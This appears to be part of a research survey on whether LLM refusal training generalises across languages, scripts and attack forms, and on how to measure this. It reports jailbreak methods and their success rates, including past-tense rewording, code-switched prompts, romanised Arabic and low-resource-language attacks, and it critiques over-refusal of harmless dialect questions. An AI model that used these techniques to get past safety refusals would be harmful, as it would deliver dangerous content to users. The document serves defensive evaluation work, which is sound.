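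### Evidence from held-out attack forms

Adversarial training has a longer history in image recognition, where researchers have found both memorisation and overfitting to a type of attack. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that continued training improved robustness on the training images but reduced it on new ones. Stopping early improved robustness on new images about as much as most of the newer training methods they compared it with. The type of attack stayed the same throughout, so this is closer to memorising examples than to overfitting to a type of attack.

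*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports that training an image classifier against one kind of small change to an image may not protect it against other kinds, and sometimes makes it more vulnerable to them. Training on several kinds at once helped, but the classifier was less robust to each kind than one trained on that kind alone. A language model has far more capacity than these classifiers, so the same trade-off may not apply when languages or attack forms are added to its refusal training data. Still, a developer who adds a new form should check that the old ones have not become more successful.

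A very small change in the form of a harmful request can be enough to get past a language model's refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when they allowed 20 rewordings of each request. Some of that increase must come from the extra attempts, but the rewordings were in fluent English, so neither poor comprehension nor an unfamiliar language can explain it. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of past-tense requests largely removed the weakness. Developers can evidently train a model to handle a form once they know about it, but the original refusal training had not generalized to this one.

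A newer experiment with held-out attacks had a much better result. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on that strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. The harmful prompts in the training data were plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The researchers then tested the model on 2,115 new harmful prompts covering nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data.

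Training OpenChat-3.5 on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts raised the share of attacks it rejected from 43.2% to 91.6%. With 60 of each, the share reached 97.4%, and the model still answered 97.0% of ordinary requests. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 4.0% to 7.6%.

These rates combine trained and unseen attacks, so they do not give the gap *G* on their own. But when Obidov and colleagues used the larger training set on another model, Vicuna, the share of attacks it rejected rose from 77.8% to all 2,115, which leaves no gap. Vicuna still answered 93.6% of ordinary requests. The add-on has only about 10,000 parameters, so it may work by amplifying a distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests. It would then have less capacity to learn the details of each attack. The test is limited because several of the unseen attacks appear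 to be closely related to GCG, and they also search for a string of tokens that defeats the model.

The same experiment shows why a high rejection rate on held-out attacks is not enough. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights on the smaller training set, Llama-3.1 rejected 98.7% of attacks but answered only 4.4% of ordinary requests. Such a model rejects trained and held-out forms of attack at almost the same rate because it refuses nearly everything.

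Adversarial training can also protect against unseen attacks, as when training on altered embeddings made models more robust to attacks in real text. But Xhonneux and colleagues interpreted R2D2's needless refusals as a sign that it had overfitted to the grammar of its harmful training prompts. They tested it with 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench, such as asking for a story. A model that recognises harm should answer such requests, so refusals suggest that it has learned the form of harmful prompts instead.

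### Mixed-language prompts

Researchers rarely test defences trained on multilingual data against forms of language-based attack that were missing from that data. Apart from tests of guard models, only two published studies seem to have run such a test, one using prompts that mix languages and the other using Arabic written in Latin letters.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* points out that mixing languages within a sentence is normal communication in many African settings, not an adversarial technique. Refusals that fail on mixed-language prompts can therefore affect people who are not trying to get around them.

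Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, used GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail request into a single prompt. The resulting test set, CSRT, has 315 prompts with about eight languages each, and English makes up roughly a fifth of the text. In all six models they compared in detail, the ASR was at least roughly double that for the English prompts. For example, it rose from 13.7% to 26.0% for GPT-4o and from 16.3% to 33.6% for Llama-3-8B.

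Claude 3 Sonnet had an ASR of 3.2% on the mixed prompts, compared with 13.4% on the Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Anthropic probably trained it on the original English requests, most of which came from Anthropic's own data. If so, its low rate may be weak evidence of how it would handle mixed-language versions of requests it had never seen. The English words in the mixed prompts might also explain why it did better on these than on the Korean ones, though nobody has tested this.

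In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested trained models on CSRT. They translated 100 English preference pairs into six other languages, giving 700 prompts in total, each in a single language.

They compared ordinary methods such as DPO with their own method, MPO, which uses the model's English behavior as a target. For each language, it calculates a reward gap,

RG = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x),

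where |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. A larger value means that the model more strongly prefers the safe reply y⁺ to the unsafe reply y⁻. In an early test on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali. MPO minimises

(β RG_ℓ − RG_en)²,

along with a penalty for changing the model's English representations. If β is 1, the loss for Bengali starts at about 2.37 and reaches zero when its gap is also 1.58. DPO has no such stopping point, since a larger margin always lowers its loss a little further. This may make MPO less likely to overfit, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

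The table compares MultiJail prompts in six of the training languages with the mixed-language prompts in CSRT. CSRT is based on MultiJail, so both tests contain the same requests. ASR here includes unrelated answers as well as harmful ones.

| ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, one language | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | Gemma-2-9B, one language | Gemma-2-9B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
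| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| MPO | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

The 5.5% for MPO on Llama is the mean of the published rates for the six languages. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 5.98%, which does not match those rates.

Llama shows little sign of overfitting. DPO lowered its attack success rate by 54% on single-language prompts and by 68% on mixed ones, and ORPO and MPO showed a similar pattern. Only supervised fine-tuning did slightly less well on mixed prompts, lowering the rate by 25%, compared with 30% on single-language prompts.

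Gemma looks more like Model C. ORPO lowered Gemma's ASR on single-language prompts but raised it on mixed-language ones, and none of the nine ordinary methods lowered its mixed-language ASR below the original rate. However, the increases are small. ORPO's was about six more successful attacks among 315 prompts. The nine results also share the same training data and test prompts, so they are not independent evidence. MPO lowered Gemma's ASR on both tests.

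Zhao and colleagues did not try the mixed-language prompts on a model trained only on English. Training on English refusals might therefore account for much of Llama's improvement, especially as the mixed prompts contain a lot of English. Four of the ten languages in the mixed prompts were also missing from the training data, so the test changed the languages as well as the form of the prompts. Since unrelated answers count as successful attacks, some of the improvement may also be due to fewer confused replies.

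Researchers have run more tests of this kind on guard models. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that mixing English with just one other language made guards worse at detecting harmful prompts. *MrGuard* trained a guard on both English and translated prompts, and compared several guards on mixed-language versions of MultiJail. Some guards, including MrGuard, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

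| Guard | Training examples | Reasoning | F1, English | F1, mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 multilingual | Yes | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English | Yes | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| DuoGuard | 1,679,000 English, 100,000 multilingual | No | 90.6 | 71.2 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 30,000 English | No | 86.7 | 45.6 |

GuardReasoner held up well with no multilingual data, while DuoGuard lost almost 20 points despite having 100,000 multilingual examples. Reasoning about what a prompt asks for may protect against this form more than extra languages do. DuoGuard's size could also explain its drop, because it has only about half a billion parameters and the other three guards have about eight billion. Size can't explain the difference between Aegis-2.0 and MrGuard, which are equally large and use the same English examples. But MrGuard added both reasoning and multilingual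 data, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Robustness to one kind of multilingual attack does not guarantee robustness to another. Meta's Llama Guard 3 lost only 3.6 points on mixed-language prompts, but when a harmful question appeared among harmless questions in lower-resource languages, its F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7. MrGuard's fell only from 96.5 to 92.4. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so unless the researchers added harmless ones, these scores do not reflect false alarms, and a guard that flagged every mixed-language prompt would score perfectly.

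*CREST* (2025) also tested guards on mixed-language prompts. Its own guards did best, and all the others except a family based on Qwen became substantially less accurate.

### Romanised script and dialect

Arabic speakers often write informal messages in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi, and speakers of many Indian languages do something similar. According to *Script Gap* (2025), 56% of the messages sent to one Indian maternal health organisation were in Latin script. The models in that study made more medical triage errors when messages were romanised, even though their reasoning often identified the patient's symptoms correctly. A model could likewise interpret a harmful romanised request correctly and still fail to refuse it.

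Zbib and colleagues tested this by training on one script and testing on another. They translated harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic speakers share, and paired them with refusals. They fine-tuned each of five models on a mixture of these pairs and harmless examples. The refusal pairs made up 5% of the mixture for four models and 20% for Fanar.

The table shows the share of prompts refused before and after this training. It measures refusals, not ASR, so a harmful prompt that gets a confused answer counts as a missed refusal.

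| Refused (%) | Harmful, standard Arabic | Harmful, romanised | Harmless, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2 → 92.3 | 70.0 → 74.8 | 45.0 → 43.3 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7 → 90.0 | 43.8 → 53.3 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 → 92.8 | 83.8 → 88.6 | 49.6 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1 → 92.8 | 22.9 → 34.8 | 14.6 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 → 92.4 | 30.0 → 43.3 | 8.3 → 11.2 |

All five models refused more harmful romanised prompts after training, so some of what they learned carried over to the new script. But the gains were generally smaller than in standard Arabic. Training removed 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's missed refusals in standard Arabic but only 19% in romanised Arabic. The gap between the two scripts grew for every model, by 1.3 to 9.8 points.

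Much of that difference existed before training, as in Model B. The two columns also come from different sets of prompts, so differences in the requests may explain part of it. Zbib and colleagues tested the original models on the same requests in both scripts, and the Qwen models and Fanar refused far fewer of the romanised ones. They do not report that comparison for the trained models. They also did not train on any romanised examples, so they offer the lack of such examples only as a possible explanation for the limited transfer.

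After training, Llama refused 88.6% of harmful prompts in romanised Arabic but also 57.1% of harmless ones, so the script itself seems to make refusal more likely. Fanar refused more harmful prompts and slightly fewer harmless ones, which is better evidence that it had learned something about harm.

The measurements are also less reliable for romanised text. GPT-4o-mini produced the romanised prompts, and people who checked 30 of them found that six were unnatural and two were invalid or had changed meaning. The automatic judge correctly classified 77.5% of the replies to romanised prompts, compared with 90% for standard Arabic. The two human annotators also found these replies hard to classify, agreeing on only 75%.

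Existing models have been tested on dialects, but it seems that no study has trained a defence on one variety and tested it on another. *SalamahBench* (2026) reworded harmful requests from standard Arabic in five regional varieties. The attack success rate rose in all five for Fanar and Karnak but did not clearly change for ALLaM. Zbib and colleagues found that, in their original models, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic had smaller effects than romanised text.

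An unfamiliar dialect can also cause needless refusals. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, tested 27 systems on harmless questions. Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 questions in Iraqi Arabic and none in standard Arabic, while the other 26 systems refused nothing. It could refuse even a question about the meaning of an ordinary Iraqi word. The researchers suggest that safety training without the dialect made its everyday vocabulary look anomalous. Six refusals are too few to establish the cause, but models from the same family without the additional safety measures answered all the questions.

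### Wider pools and faster repairs

One response to overfitting is to train on so many forms of attack that no single feature is common to all of them. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched real chatbot conversations for ways users had tried to get around refusals. They found about 5,700 groups of tactics and combined them to write new attacks. Their training set, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples, including plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind.

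A pool like this makes shortcuts based on one tactic less useful, but WildJailbreak is in English. Translating it would give every language the same English tactics and still leave out mixed languages, romanised text and dialects. The past-tense result also suggests that breadth alone is not enough, because a collection of elaborate tactics can miss a very simple one.

Microsoft built repeated testing into the development of its Phi-3 models, using a "break-fix" cycle described in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024). A red team attacks the trained model to find failures. Developers add examples based on the failures they want to fix, retrain the model and return it to the red team. The cycle can use human attackers, who notice ordinary ways of writing that the automated search in adversarial training might miss.

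Each cycle adds a held-out form of attack to the training data, so success on that attack no longer tests whether robustness carries over to new ones. The developers need new attacks each time, preferably from people who have not seen the training data. In a multilingual setting, they also need red-teamers who mix languages or use dialects themselves, or they will probably keep repairing mainly the failures that occur in English.

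Such repairs can be useful even if the model learns nothing general from them. Suppose that 95% of harmful attempts use known attack forms and 5% use new ones. Before training, the known forms succeed 30% of the time and the new ones 20%. Training lowers the first rate to 1% and leaves the second unchanged. The gap *G* rises from −10 to 19 points, but the overall success rate falls from 29.5% to just under 2%. A developer who avoided training on known attacks for fear of overfitting would leave the model vulnerable to the forms used in most harmful attempts. But the training does nothing to stop an attacker who is willing to look for a new form.

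In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that new attacks will appear and try to shorten the time they remain useful. They have a language model generate many variations of a few observed attacks. Their best method then trains a classifier on these variations to block similar prompts before they reach the main model. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, it cut the ASR by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like those it had seen, and by a factor of more than 15 on a set that differed from them. If an attack had succeeded 24% of the time, its success rate would fall below 0.1% in the first case and below 1.6% in the second. The classifier still protects better against familiar attacks, but unfamiliar ones also succeed much less often than before.

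Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first example of a new attack. That may take longer in Hausa or romanised Arabic than in English, particularly if the monitoring tools handle those prompts badly. The generated examples would probably need to cover other languages too. The English-only detector in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* missed most jailbreaks in other languages, so a classifier trained only on English examples of a new attack could miss the same attack in another language.

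## Measuring robustness across languages and attack forms

To tell whether a model recognises harm or only the kinds of prompts in its training data, researchers need to test some languages and attack forms that the training left out. Suppose a developer trains a model on direct requests and role plays in English and on direct requests in Thai. The training data contain no Swahili and no harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. The possible test prompts then form a grid:

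| | Direct request | Role play | Past-tense question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Trained | Trained | New form |
| Thai | Trained | New combination | New form |
| Swahili | New language | New language | New language and form |

The Swahili row tests whether refusals carry over to a new language, and the past-tense column tests whether they carry over to a new attack form. Thai role plays test whether the model can combine what it learned from Thai requests and English role plays. Swahili past-tense prompts, in the bottom right corner, are the hardest test of general robustness because both the language and the attack form are new.

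A developer can't predict the attack success rate (ASR) in the corner cell from the rates in the other cells. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested an attack that relies on the structure of the prompt. The attack raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero to 80–90%, but it was weaker in a lower-resource language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that text attacks were weaker in Spanish than in English, while attacks through images were stronger. A low ASR in the corner cell after training may therefore only mean that the attack never worked in Swahili, so developers need to measure every cell before training as well as after.

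Each combination of language and attack also needs matched harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. *Minionese* comes close to providing this, with 18 languages, four kinds of attack and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A developer could train on separate prompts that cover some of the 72 combinations and use the benchmark to test the rest.

### Splits and controls

The test prompts must come from different seeds than the training prompts. Suppose each seed has ten language versions and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all prompts to training. The chance that a test prompt has none of its nine other versions in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test prompt would have a translation in the training data, so a model could do well by remembering the request. *How I Aligned Your Model* prevents this by splitting the prompts by seed.

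Seeds from separate datasets can still overlap. Of the 400 English prompts in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, for example, 172 are adapted from four older datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. A developer who trains on one of those datasets should remove the related prompts from the test.

The second control is a model trained on the same number of examples in English alone. Suppose the ASR for past-tense Swahili prompts is 40% before training, 22% after training on 6,000 English examples, and 20% after training on 6,000 examples in six languages. The multilingual training lowered the rate by 20 points, but only 2 of those points can be due to the added languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues' training pools differed too much in size for this comparison. A developer can also equalise the number of distinct requests by using the same 6,000 seeds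 in both pools and translating each into one randomly chosen language for the multilingual pool.

Detecting small differences in ASR requires many prompts. If 2 of 100 attacks in a cell succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Researchers need about 375 prompts per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 6%, or somewhat fewer if both models get the same prompts. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, and several of the studies described earlier used 100.

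### Mistranslated prompts

Even a well-designed grid produces wrong results if its prompts are mistranslated. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo and colleagues had native speakers rate MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. Of the 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems, although the dataset's developers had used native speakers as translators. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

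A mistranslation that turns a harmful question into a harmless one can make a model look safer, or less safe if the judge treats an answer as compliance with the original question. Only 43% of the replies to the Bengali question about cars counted as safe, so the mistranslation may have made the models look worse.

Poor translation can also weaken an attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tested multi-turn conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8% when human attackers replaced automated ones, and the paper concludes that translation quality is the critical factor. But people can improve an attack in other ways. The gain was only 1 point in Swahili and was largest in Afrikaans, at 20 points, even though Afrikaans probably has the best machine translation of the four. The four published gains average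 11.5 points, which does not match the overall rise of 16 points.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

A judge can create a language gap where none exists. Let *p* be the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s p + f (1 − p).

Suppose that 4% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Yoruba. With *s* = 95% and *f* = 1% in English, the judge reports a rate of 4.8%. With *s* = 60% and *f* = 5% in Yoruba, it reports 7.2%. Researchers can correct for this by calculating

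p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f),

but they need enough human labels in each language to estimate *s* and *f*.

Published checks usually report how often the judge and human raters agree, which is less informative. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.41% of replies, averaged over ten languages. But if only 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

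κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that labels everything safe would have a κ of zero, and a perfect judge would have a κ of 1. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with bilingual raters in South Asian languages and found a κ of about 0.64.

Koyejo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge. Its agreement with two human evaluators (average κ) was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali, 0.74 in Javanese and 1.00 in Swahili. However, each figure comes from only 30 replies, and the human checks in Swahili relied on Google Translate.

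People also agree less about replies in some languages, which may be harder to judge. When Atil and colleagues had native speakers label replies, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 in English and 0.70 in Bengali. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the RTP-LX study found that models acting as judges in 28 languages had difficulty with harms that depend on context, such as microaggressions. A judge's good record in English doesn't show that it works in other languages or for these harms. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares methods for judging jailbreaks on two datasets, both entirely in English.

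### Unusable answers

Some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, Cohere Labs describes models that replied to mixed-language prompts in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of answering it, or wrote something incoherent. A judge with only two labels has to classify these replies as either safe or harmful, and studies make opposite choices. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to count incoherent replies as safe, while Qin and colleagues counted invalid replies as successful attacks.

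The choice can matter more than anything else in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues published separate counts for Llama-3-8B, apparently before any of their fine-tuning. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 88 replies safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. In English, it labelled 305 safe, 9 unsafe and none invalid. The same replies therefore give three different success rates in Swahili:

| Treatment of invalid replies | English ASR (%) | Swahili ASR (%) |
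|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 2.9 | 41.5 |
| Left out | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Counted as successful attacks | 2.9 | 71.7 |

A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled about as many Swahili replies unsafe (133) but only 71 invalid, so the line between safe and invalid is uncertain.

These counts also help interpret Qin and colleagues' self-distillation results. They started from the same model, and their combined rate for Swahili before training was 69.5%, close to the 71.7% in the last row, so harmful answers alone probably fell from around 40% to at most 4.1%.

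### Safety by failure

Counting unusable answers as safe gives a model credit for failing to understand. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They tested three models that accept images and text. PALO and PARROT gained most of their multilingual ability late in training, from translated instructions. Qwen3-VL was trained on multilingual data at several stages.

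In the text-only test, which paired each harmful request with a black image, PALO and PARROT gave unsafe replies to between 24% and 33% of requests in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in these two languages and instead described imaginary pictures or repeated filler text. Qwen3-VL had a higher unsafe rate in Bengali (16%) than in English (3%). This seems to be because it understood Bengali well enough to answer harmful requests, while PALO understood the language poorly.

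Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL has "genuine cross-lingual safety", a stronger claim than their results support. When the harmful text appeared inside an image, the model refused between 4% and 21% of requests, depending on the languages, and gave unsafe replies to between 5% and 16%. At least 63% of its replies were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe, and in some of these cases the model may not have understood the request.

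*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their mean rate of harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful responses in English, but only 23.3% to 60.8% in the six other languages tested. In most of the rest, the models failed to produce a usable answer.

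One remedy is to measure comprehension directly. In the study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, native speakers judged whether each reply showed that the model had understood the prompt. Qwen3-32B had an ASR of 1% in Yoruba but understood only 8% of the prompts, so its low ASR is not evidence of safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ASR of 6% is evidence of safety, because it understood 92% of the prompts.

Replies to harmful prompts are a poor way to measure comprehension, because a short refusal may not show whether the model understood. GPT-4o mini scored 50% for comprehension in English and 72% in Yoruba. It almost certainly understands English better, but it refused 47% of the English prompts and only 1% of the Yoruba ones.

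Matched harmless prompts help distinguish refusal from misunderstanding. *SpeechJBB* (2026) used them to test speech models on prompts that mixed two languages. The models answered 70.9% of harmless prompts in a single language and 55.7% of mixed ones, so mixing reduced comprehension. But the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 16.4% to 20.9% with mixing. Misunderstanding alone should have lowered that rate, so mixing must also have weakened the models' refusals.

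### Separating the causes of failure

Koyejo and colleagues tried to separate several causes of unsafe replies with item response theory, a method for estimating students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The researchers used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages and collected ten replies to each from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million replies in total. Their model gives the probability that model *j* replies safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

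P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

θ_j is the model's general level of safety, and δ_jL is its additional strength or weakness in the language. β_i is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and γ_L is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt. τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. Finally, α_i measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

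A model with θ = 1.5 has a σ(1.5), or 82%, chance of replying safely in English to a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1. In a language with γ = 0.3, this drops to 77%, a small effect that applies to every such prompt. If the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, perhaps because of a mistranslation, the probability drops to 31%. An ordinary ASR would mix these two effects.

The replies alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 for a language and lowering every τ in that language by 1 gives exactly the same predictions. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally difficult across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical prior that pulls the other values of τ towards zero unless there is strong evidence in the data against it.

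In simulations that resembled the real data, up to 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, meaning their difficulty varied with language. In the worst simulation, where half of all prompts were harder outside English, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. The estimates of γ therefore depend on assumptions that the researchers could only partly check.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Koyejo and colleagues report that the largest values of τ tend to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. The result for theft depends heavily on the question about hot-wiring a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 highest values. Without those seven, the average for theft among the top 100 would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, below the average for most other kinds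 of harm.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was less safe in English than in any other language. The 61 configurations are not independent, because they come from only 16 models, each run at up to four sampling settings. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. At the standard setting, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts does not seem to explain this gap, because a check found incomprehension in only about 2% of Grok's replies, and removing them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. For DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was about 3%, the differences between languages must be much smaller.

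When the researchers repeated the test on XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than before. The reversal is therefore not limited to one dataset, though which models show it depends partly on the dataset used.

### Average and worst-case rates

An average over languages describes the risk from people who each use their own language. An attacker can try many languages and needs only one to work. If each of 60 languages lets a request through 2% of the time, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is

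1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

An average ASR of 2% would then correspond to a worst-case rate of 70%.

In practice, the same requests tend to succeed in several languages, which lowers the worst-case rate. At one extreme, 2% of requests succeed in every language and the rest in none, so the average and worst-case rates are both 2%. In an intermediate case, 10% of requests each have a 20% chance of succeeding in any given language, and the other 90% never succeed. The average is still 2%, but the worst-case rate is about 10% because almost every vulnerable request succeeds in at least one language.

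More generally, if a request succeeds with probability *q* in each language, and *q* can vary across requests, the worst-case rate is 1 − E[(1 − q)⁶⁰], where E is the average over requests. For a given average *q*, this rate is highest when every request has the same *q*.

The MultiJail results from 2023 fall between these extremes. If successes had been independent across languages, an attacker using nine languages would have succeeded on about 62% of direct requests to ChatGPT and about 43% of those to GPT-4. The measured rates were 44.76% and 27.30%, respectively.

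Worst-case rates are also very sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 45% of requests when each is tried in 60 languages. Researchers should therefore have people check the attacks judged successful before reporting a worst-case rate. They should also give the number of attempts per request and compare the result with the same number of attempts in English.

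### Why estimates of the language gap differ

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement between studies. Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali, while Qwen3-VL was much safer in English. The choice of languages also matters, because a language's resource level only roughly predicts how safe a model's replies will be. In Zhang and colleagues' counts for Llama-3-8B, 12% of replies were unsafe in Bengali, 17% in Italian and 41% in Swahili. A study that compared only Bengali with Italian would have found Bengali safer, even though it is the lower-resource language.

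Changing the judge model can shift a measured unsafe rate by as much as some of the published gaps between languages. When Koyejo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2 to judge the same replies, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, DeepSeek's rate fell from 2.8% to 2.0%.

Studies calculate their rates from different sets of prompts and replies. Migone's bypass rates include only prompts that a model answered safely in English, whereas most other studies include every prompt. Some studies also exclude invalid replies. These percentages measure different quantities, so averaging them would be meaningless. If studies published the number of refusals, harmful replies and invalid replies in each language, readers could calculate comparable rates.

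### What developers report

Developers' reports have given little information about multilingual safety training. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) examined system reports for 24 of the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty models had wide multilingual support, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. This count is from May 2025, so it does not cover reports on 2026 models.

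Tests for the most serious misuse still have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks are "especially concentrated in English". The Forum added that it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it, or both cause safety to get worse in other languages.

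A developer can find out whether the weakness is in the model or its classifiers by testing the model with and without them. If the model answers harmful Swahili requests, it may need more refusal training. If the model refuses but the classifiers miss the same requests, the product may look safe until someone finds an attack form that gets past the model's refusals.
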